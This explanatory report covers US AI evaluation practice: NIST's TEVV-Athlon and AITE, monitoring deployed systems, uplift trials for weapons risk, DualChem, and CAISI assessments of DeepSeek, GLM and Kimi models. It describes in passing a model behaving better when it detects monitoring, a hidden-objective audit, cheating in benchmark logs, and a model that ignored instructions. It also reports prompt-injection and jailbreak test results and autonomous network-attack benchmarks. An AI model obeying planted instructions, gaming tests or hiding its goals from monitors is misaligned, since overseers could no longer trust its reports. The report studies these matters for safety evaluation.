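Organisations design their own test scenarios under NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework (NIST AI 200-2), whereas ARIA's were already written. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its use. NIST released the draft on August 7, 2026, and took comments until October 6. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an organisation tests its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" tied to what it wants to measure. Marks (2026) names the framework's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*.

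**Articulate and organize.** The organisation states its objectives. The shops want to decide whether the agent may keep issuing refunds without a person's approval. This question is much narrower than whether the agent is good, and they cannot answer it with the 92% benchmark score.

**Define and construct.** The chain chooses what to measure and builds the tests. It might pick correct outcomes, truthful statements about refunds, and privacy as its three Blocks. Its Events could be a replay of old chats, a red-teaming day, and a two-week trial on a small share of live chats. One Tool could be a program that compares what the agent told customers with the payment records.

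**Apply and measure.** The chain runs the tests and gets, say, these results:

| Block | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 300 old chats, replayed with the current policy | 91% correct |
| Truthful statements about refunds | Payment records from the live trial | 25 of 400 promised refunds never went out |
| Privacy | Staff posing as other customers | 2 of 40 attempts obtained an address |

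**Synthesize and interrogate.** The chain works out what the results mean for its decision. The agent seems good enough to answer questions about the policy, but a person should approve refunds until someone fixes the software, and the agent should stop reading out addresses. The chain also asks what it failed to test. For example, a January trial would include few people returning air conditioners.

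Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, likes that the draft has no standard list of tests to pass. He reports that NIST discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target. If the chain paid its supplier based on the share of chats marked "resolved", the supplier could raise that share by making the agent close chats sooner. Partly for this reason, NIST recommends several complementary kinds of test, including tests in real conditions.

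The weakness of this approach is that the chain must know which failures to look for before it can build an Event around them, and a small firm may have nobody with that knowledge. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by GovCIO Media, makes the related point that developers probably know how to measure systems better than many of the organisations that deploy them.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

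NIST's Information Technology Laboratory also runs common tests, in which every model gets the same data, task and scoring. The newest, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), offers two ways to take part (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply a task and an original dataset that nobody else can get, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST publishes each model's name and scores on a leaderboard.

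Keeping the data secret guards against contamination and allows tests on data that its owners do not want published. NIST aims to eventually handle hundreds of datasets and tasks, but AITE began with the three that NIST's *AITE Overview* describes.

| Subject | Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Read images from quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
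| Genomics | Help to check genetic variants in images of the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Spot emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

In the quantum test, a model gives the probabilities that an image shows two dots, one dot or none. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists a mean squared error of 0.27 for an example model, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.30, where zero is perfect. If NIST averages the error over the three probabilities, as the name suggests, the model did worse than a program that always gave each one as one-third, which would score 0.22 or better. This was only a demonstration with a model from fall 2025, so it does not show what the best models can do.

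AITE continues a long line of NIST tests. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, the work began with fingerprint systems in the late 1960s and has since covered thousands of systems. NIST has tested speaker recognition, which identifies people by voice, since 1996. In its open tests, NIST sent recordings to laboratories, which returned scores. *Design of the upcoming NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Vendor Test (SREVT 2016)* (Stanford, Aulov and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for a pilot that would use sequestered recordings instead.

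NIST tests face recognition software in a similar way. In 2018 developers handed over finished software, and NIST ran it on databases with 30.2 million photographs that the developers could not see, Machine Design reported. A developer who submits often enough can still use the scores to tune the software to the hidden data, so NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the face tests limits developers to one submission every four months in most cases.

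The appliance chain could offer AITE its old chats and learn which model handles them best. But this would test only the models, not the chain's refund software. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting a model's AITE results to carry over to new data and tasks, although this may change in some cases once there are many more tests.

### Six things to monitor after release

Even a well-designed pre-release test covers only the conditions its designers expected. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), argue that monitoring must continue after release because models can give different answers to the same input and real users behave in ways that laboratories do not reproduce. They sort monitoring into six categories, which the chain could use as follows.

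| Category | What the chain could watch |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether outcomes get worse after the supplier updates the model |
| Operations | Time-outs in the refund software |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the agent's answers |
| Security | Attempts to trick the agent into paying out |
| Compliance | Whether refunds follow consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the agent affects customers' well-being across the whole chain |

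The main finding is that practitioners agree on the need for monitoring but lack trusted methods for it. Many of the obstacles would be familiar to the chain:

- It often does not know the right answer at the time. It may learn that a refund failed only when the customer complains weeks later.
- Its records are split between the chat program, the payment company and the model's supplier.
- Pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy customers, or nobody.
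- Chats contain personal information, which limits who may read them and whether the chain can share them.
- Customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring, and companies have reasons to keep bad results private.

Cost is another obstacle. If 1% of chats go badly wrong, an employee who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no bad ones. Reading 300 reduces this to 5%, but the employee would have to repeat the review after every important change to the system. Automated reviewers are cheaper, though workshop participants were unsure how to combine them with human ones.

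Buyers also cannot see much of what is inside a system. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. A model might behave better when it detects monitoring, which would make the records misleading.

Some basic questions remain unsettled, including who should monitor a system, how often, and who must fix the problems found. The chain, the model's developer and the payment company in the example could each reasonably expect one of the others to notice the missing refunds. Participants also wanted guidance on reporting incidents. Incident reports can serve as monitoring data if someone collects them.

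Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal employees, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a meeting of the NIST AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme. The results are decent evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they do not show how often deployed systems fail or how many organisations monitor them. The team worked from notes, not recordings. It included only papers released by June 2025, so it probably understates the problems with agents, which companies have adopted widely since.

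Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. The ARIA pilot is consistent with this, since users and annotators judged the same applications quite differently.

### Testing before the government buys

Federal agencies face the chain's problem on a larger scale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs USAi, a suite of generative AI tools that federal agencies can experiment with, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST says CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support evaluation during procurement for USAi.

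Evaluating models before agencies buy them gives CAISI's measurement work a practical use without any new regulatory power, because an agency can decline to buy a model. It also saves each agency from testing the same model. But an evaluation at the procurement stage comes before most of the problems in NIST AI 800-4 can appear. An agency that connects an approved model to its own records has built a new system, and has to test and monitor that system itself. A memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, already requires federal agencies to conduct continuous monitoring.

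### Common tests or tailored ones

One objection to tailored tests is that their results cannot be compared. Suppose the appliance chain reports that its agent fails in 9% of cases and a rival reports 2%. The rival's agent may be better, or its test may have left out refunds. Companies that write their own tests also have an incentive to make them easy. Even when a single laboratory does all the testing, as in ARIA, scores from different tasks are not comparable.

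Defenders of tailored tests reply that a common test may suit nobody. AITE's public-safety measure illustrates this well. A detection cost function adds up the expected cost of two kinds of mistake:

cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an emergency) + (cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate × share without one)

Suppose 1% of images show an emergency and a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss. System A misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 2% of the other images. System B misses 2% of emergencies but raises false alarms on 10% of the other images.

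| Cost of a miss | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.03 | 0.10 | A |
| 1,000 units | 1.02 | 0.30 | B |

A small fire service that must send a crew to every alarm might prefer A, while a chemical plant with a guard already watching the screens might prefer B. A leaderboard has to use one weighting of errors, so its ranking could be wrong for either one.

Whether a common test or a tailored one is better depends on the decision. Someone choosing between ten suppliers needs a common test, because ten separate tests by the suppliers are close to useless for comparing them. The chain needs a tailored test for its decision about refunds, and it hardly matters whether another company could compare the result.

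Organisations can also regain some comparability between their tests with little effort. If a tester publishes the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, the fire service and the plant can each decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Shops could agree on a shared set of refund and privacy cases and add their own, and GSA could do the same for agencies. Suppliers would soon tune their systems to the shared cases, so a neutral body would have to keep the cases secret and replace them from time to time, much as NIST withholds its test data in AITE.

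## Testing whether a model helps people cause serious harm

The concern with weapons and cyberattacks is that a model could competently help someone who intends harm. Testers can't run a trial in which volunteers build a weapon, so they use written questions and harmless practical tasks, and they disagree about what the results mean.

### Knowledge, solo ability and uplift

Take a harmless task, growing a pure culture of baker's yeast in a laboratory. A tester could measure three things about a language model:

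- its knowledge, by asking it written questions about keeping a culture clean
- its solo ability, by giving it tools and seeing how much it gets done without a person
- its uplift, by counting how many more beginners succeed with the model than with a search engine and textbooks

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might answer every question about yeast correctly and still provide almost no uplift, because the same facts are in any textbook. People using a model may also do worse than the model would alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices solve biology problems on a computer, with some novices using language models and others using only the internet. Scale AI, which ran the study with the non-profit SecureBio, notes that the best model working alone often beat the novices who used models.

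Which measure matters most depends on the danger.

| Danger | Most important measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Uplift | A person still has to get materials and do physical work |
| Cyberattacks | Solo ability, then uplift | A model with the right tools can carry out an attack entirely through a computer |
| Nuclear weapons | Knowledge | The materials are very hard to get, so a major worry is that a model will reveal or work out secret design information |

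These are rough priorities. If a model could run an automated laboratory, its ability to do biology on its own would matter much more. Uplift also matters in cybersecurity, since a model might turn an amateur criminal into a competent one. But a tester who studied only amateurs would miss what the model can do by itself. The classified test under Executive Order 14409 covers models' cyber capabilities.

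Knowledge is the easiest of the three to test, because a benchmark needs no volunteers. A model that gets most of the questions about a procedure wrong probably can't guide anyone through it, but a high score doesn't show whether the model provides uplift.

### Five choices in an uplift study

NIST released its draft guideline on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026. The United States has no settled federal method for these studies until NIST finishes the guideline. Researchers have already run several, however, and written about the problems that arise.

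Most of these tests are randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a social science framework with four principles for checking whether a trial's statistics are sound, whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures the intended ability, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. It adds a fifth principle, that other people should be able to check and repeat the work, and derives 33 guidelines from the five. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people who run such trials about the problems they meet.

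In practice, someone planning a trial has to make five main choices.

Participants should resemble the people the tester is worried about, but it is hard to recruit people who resemble terrorists. Researchers often recruit novices. But a model that slightly improves a novice's poor chances may be less dangerous than one that gets a trained biologist past a last obstacle, and a trial of novices cannot detect help of the second kind. Participants' skill with AI matters too. Paskov and colleagues found that users' proficiency varies and keeps changing, so this year's novices may get more from the same model than last year's did.

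The measured uplift from a model depends on the comparison group. Suppose 40% of beginners grow clean yeast with a model, 20% with the internet and 5% with no help. The uplift is 20 percentage points over the internet and 35 over no help. The comparison with the internet is usually the relevant one, since a would-be attacker already has internet access. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the advantage from a model was unusually small on one set of virology questions, and Scale AI thinks this was because participants received a key reference paper. Keeping an "internet-only" group away from AI is also getting harder, because search engines now show AI-written answers.

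The tester also has to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Testing with them on measures what an ordinary customer can get, while testing with them off measures what someone could get by stealing the model or finding a way around the safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so the difference between the two results may be smaller than developers would like.

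The test task has to be safe and legal but still require the skills that make the dangerous task hard. A written plan is easy to mark but is weak evidence that someone can carry it out. Laboratory work is more realistic but slow and expensive.

Researchers can measure the outcome of a trial by counting the people who finish the whole task or by giving credit for each step. Finishing is closer to the actual concern, but if hardly anyone finishes, the trial has almost no data on it, so it's sensible to record both. Researchers should say in advance which outcome is the main one, because with ten to choose from, one will often look impressive by chance.

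A report of the study needs to give the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the number of people who dropped out, and every outcome the researchers measured, with the uncertainty in each. Some of the method may have to stay secret, even though others should be able to repeat the study. One way around this is to share the full protocol with a few trusted laboratories.

NIST has also complained that many AI evaluations in general lack relevant human baselines and that some presentations of results omit error bars. Uplift studies have a human baseline by design, so error bars tend to be the bigger problem for them.

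### When a doubled success rate may be chance

In an invented example, a tester randomly divides 60 beginners into two groups of 30 and asks them to grow the yeast. Twelve (40%) succeed with the model and six (20%) with the internet alone, so the success rate is twice as high with the model.

The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

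where *p* is the success rate in a group and *n* the number of people in it. Here that is √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30), or about 11.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 20-point difference, so it runs from about −3 to 43 points. The model might more than triple the success rate, or make people slightly worse. If the model made no difference and everyone had a 30% chance of success, a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would still turn up in about one study in eight.

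With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 13–27 points. The tester would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 40%.

The result of the study of 60 people is compatible with no uplift and also with an uplift of 40 points, so it would be a mistake to report only "no significant uplift". In a drug trial, the company must show an effect because the usual fear is approving a drug that does nothing. Missing a real effect is the more dangerous error in a safety test, and a developer who would prefer to find nothing can get that result by running a small study.

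One remedy is to decide beforehand how much uplift is tolerable, and call a model safe in this respect only if the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 10 percentage points, the success rate is 20% and the model truly makes no difference, the tester needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of meeting this standard. Few laboratories could train and supervise 500 beginners, so a tester will often have to combine a smaller trial with other evidence.

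### DualChem

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI, is the first benchmark from a joint research agreement that Scale signed with NIST's center in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Government experts also advised on the benchmark's scope and how to classify the questions.

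The benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules, making and purifying them, and checking the result. Chemists wrote the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed each one. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that an answer could serve either legitimate research or harm. Many older safety benchmarks contain openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse from the wording alone, so Scale wanted questions that a graduate student and someone planning a poisoning might ask in the same words.

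Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports results for more than 30 models:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the models | About 50% |
| Accuracy of the best models | About 67% |
| People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry, without a model | About 32% |
| The same kind of participants, with a model | About 48% |

People with a model therefore scored about as well as the average model did alone, and well below the best ones. The 16-point rise measures uplift, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the comparison group could use. FedScoop explains "uplift" as help beyond what a person already knows, which is a lower bar than help beyond what a person could look up. Scale's announcement also omits the number of participants and the margin of error. Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to learn how much a novice gains, but a participant with a chemistry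 degree is not quite a novice.

DualChem also tests whether models notice when a question is risky. Models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway, and across models, spotting a risk was only weakly connected to refusing. Scale also asked models to rate how serious the risk was, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'.

Answering a dual-use question is sometimes right, since a model that refused all of them would be useless to a graduate student. A good model would refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low. Sehwag says the researchers looked for this pattern and did not find it, which is a more serious problem than the number of questions answered. It suggests that training a model to recognise sensitive subjects will do little unless the model can also judge how sensitive they are. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be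 enough protection.

Scale has kept the questions secret to prevent contamination. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any area the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in saying this, but having a company build the tests makes some sense for a center with $10 million a year. The arrangement depends on the government having experts who can tell the company which questions matter.

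### The Energy Department's laboratories

For nuclear weapons, most of those experts work at the Department of Energy's laboratories. NIST's center leads only unclassified evaluations, and nuclear secrecy is unusually strict. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government declassifies it. An AI company therefore cannot simply write an answer key for a test of weapons design. Even telling the company that its model's answer was correct could reveal a secret.

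In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, to test whether its Claude models could contribute to nuclear proliferation.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the partners had also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the government could safely share. In a test on a few hundred invented conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because a spy would try to sound like a student. Still, the method is clever, because it gives the company a useful safeguard without revealing the secrets behind the warning signs.

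Less of biology is secret, so the laboratories' contribution there is partly practical. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how well models that can process images and speech could help both experts and novices with standard laboratory tasks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, as in other uplift studies. Including experts was a good decision, because a trial with novices alone would miss any help the models give experts.

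The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up the TRAINS task force in November 2024, and ten Department of Energy laboratories were to take part. The task force covered nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Because the institute already had relationships with AI companies, agencies would not each have to negotiate access to every model.

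TRAINS continued through the change of administration and the center's first change of name, and NIST still listed it in March 2026. The center's current web page does not name it, but coordinating evaluations with other agencies is still one of the center's six tasks, so the work may be continuing with or without the task force.

### Whether harmless tasks predict harm

The best evidence that written tests exaggerate the danger comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They were randomly assigned to two groups, one allowed to use language models and the other limited to the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

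Of the participants with access to models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Models at the time already did well on biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks were a poor guide to what novices could do in a lab. A common explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and cannot easily put into words, so a model's instructions may not be enough for someone who has never used a pipette.

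The trial is weaker evidence of no uplift than it first appears, because those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 points, and a rise of six points would nearly double the completion rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

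Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. Their novices had up to 13 hours for the longest of eight sets of problems, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The effect is too large to be chance, but the participants never had to handle equipment, so the result doesn't show whether a lack of tacit knowledge would have stopped them.

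In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations between participants and models in the laboratory trial. The models had often given wrong advice, including about which materials and method to use. Some participants may therefore have failed because of bad instructions, regardless of their manual skill. The researchers also tested newer models, which gave correct advice more often.

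The disagreement depends largely on how much of the failure in 2025 came from bad advice and how much from a lack of hands-on skill. If bad advice was mostly to blame, rising benchmark scores are a real reason for concern, and the trial's result is already out of date. If the problem was mostly a lack of skill, models can keep improving on benchmarks for years without helping novices much. Rodriguez and colleagues show that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, but they do not show that people with better advice would have succeeded.

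Even a perfect laboratory trial would cover only part of the path to an attack, because an attacker also has to want to cause mass harm, get materials, avoid the police and release the result. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, is mostly about how far existing measurements are from an estimate of actual risk. A proxy can contribute to such an estimate but cannot replace it. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a person has a 50% chance of completing each with the internet or 60% with a model. The chance of completing all five is then about 3% with the internet and 8% with the model.

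| | With the internet | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at each step | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of completing all five steps | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| The same, with a further step that 1 person in 100 gets past | 0.03% | 0.08% |

A modest uplift at each step multiplies the overall chance of success by 2.5. The extra step doesn't change this ratio but makes success rare in both columns. A trial on harmless tasks can estimate the ratio for the steps it imitates, but not how many people will try or how hard the other steps are. Those two factors matter just as much to the danger, and police and intelligence agencies are more likely to know about them.

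Harmless tasks are still useful, particularly when people fail them. If beginners with a model's best help cannot finish an easier and safer version of a task, most of them would probably fail at the dangerous one too. Success on the harmless version is harder to interpret, but it is a good reason to run a more realistic test or to strengthen the model's safeguards in the meantime. This reasoning works only if the model helped as fully as it could, the participants had enough time, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference.

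The most informative next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people, including some with training. Standard task libraries and version-controlled testing infrastructure, two of the solutions Paskov and colleagues describe, would make this easier. Researchers could then give each new generation of models the same tasks and see whether better advice helps more people succeed in the laboratory.

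## What published government assessments of models found

Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires access to it, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. NIST's center gets access to some models through voluntary agreements with American developers, and it downloads others that anyone can download. Its best-known public reports since September 2025 are about Chinese models, most of them downloadable.

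### Agreements and downloads

The center, then called AISI, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Renamed CAISI, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers give the center access to models before and after release, and can also supply versions that the public never gets. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the abilities of three American models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off, because a refusal reveals little about whether a model could do the task.

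The developer can release a model whatever the testers find, because NIST has no power to delay a release or order a repair. Since the results are confidential, the public may never learn what the center found.

CAISI can test an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, without an agreement with the developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might behave differently, particularly in tests of safeguards.

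The earliest public results came from joint work with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, UK AISI). Under a 2024 memorandum, the two institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. By the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and UK AISI still lists both tests.

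### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI's first assessment of Chinese models, published in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. In December, CAISI (2025) compared their scores with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows some of the results as percentages of tasks solved. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an American open-weight model.

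| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 77.6 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 36.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4 at mathematics and about as well at science, but it scored 30 points lower at exploiting security flaws. CAISI found cheating in about 5% of CVE-Bench logs, which is too little to explain a difference that large. DeepSeek's disadvantage was mostly in long tasks with tools.

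The September report also found that, when working as an agent, R1-0528 was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in its material. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American comparison models answered 8%.

CAISI also tested political content by asking questions and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the answers agreed with. In the December test, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the agreement. These scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September.

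### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the figure of eight months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and chose them before seeing the results. The table lists five of the nine.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
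|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Overall ability score | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

The ability score comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students and questions. It estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, as does the method in NIST AI 800-3. CAISI gives each domain equal weight and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 should have about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

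To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI looked for an older American model at V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the leading models from each country, and the American line was ahead by roughly the same amount.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, since they put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond but was 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A developer can tune a model to public benchmarks, or publish only the flattering ones. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. (CAISI ran only part of that benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest.)

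CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, because the company had an interest in the answer and CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance. But it averages quite different abilities. V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and no better than GPT-5.4 mini at security puzzles, so weighting the domains differently would change the number of months.

The eight-month figure also depends on how fast the leading models improve. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6, released that February. That gap is larger than the 199 points between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. A model can therefore stay eight months behind while the difference in capability grows a lot.

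CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro on seven benchmarks with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven, and the differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the gaps were about six months overall and about four months on cybersecurity.

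As with DeepSeek, the averages hide large differences between benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but 41.7% on PortBench, against 80.1%. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Small choices by the testers also affected scores; for example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used instructions that Z.ai recommended.

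In this report, CAISI tested security and safeguards separately. For security, it had GLM-5.2 work as an agent in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed-weight models.

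Safeguard tests gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

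CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts to try to get past the model's refusals. Someone who has the weights can alter them to remove the refusals.

### Kimi K3, tested with the British institute

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They used ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

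| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying the network attack, which it finished in one of ten attempts. The two best American models had managed six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%, so the average step reached is a more informative comparison. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had access.

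GLM-5.2 scored 24% here, compared with 21.4% (standard error 0.9 points) in CAISI's own report a week earlier. Neither report explains the difference. Even with the same benchmark, a gap of a point or two between models from separate reports means very little.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

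eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for the model. GLM-5.3 scores 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scores 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Its ExploitBench score is well over twice what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

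The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on carrying out 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

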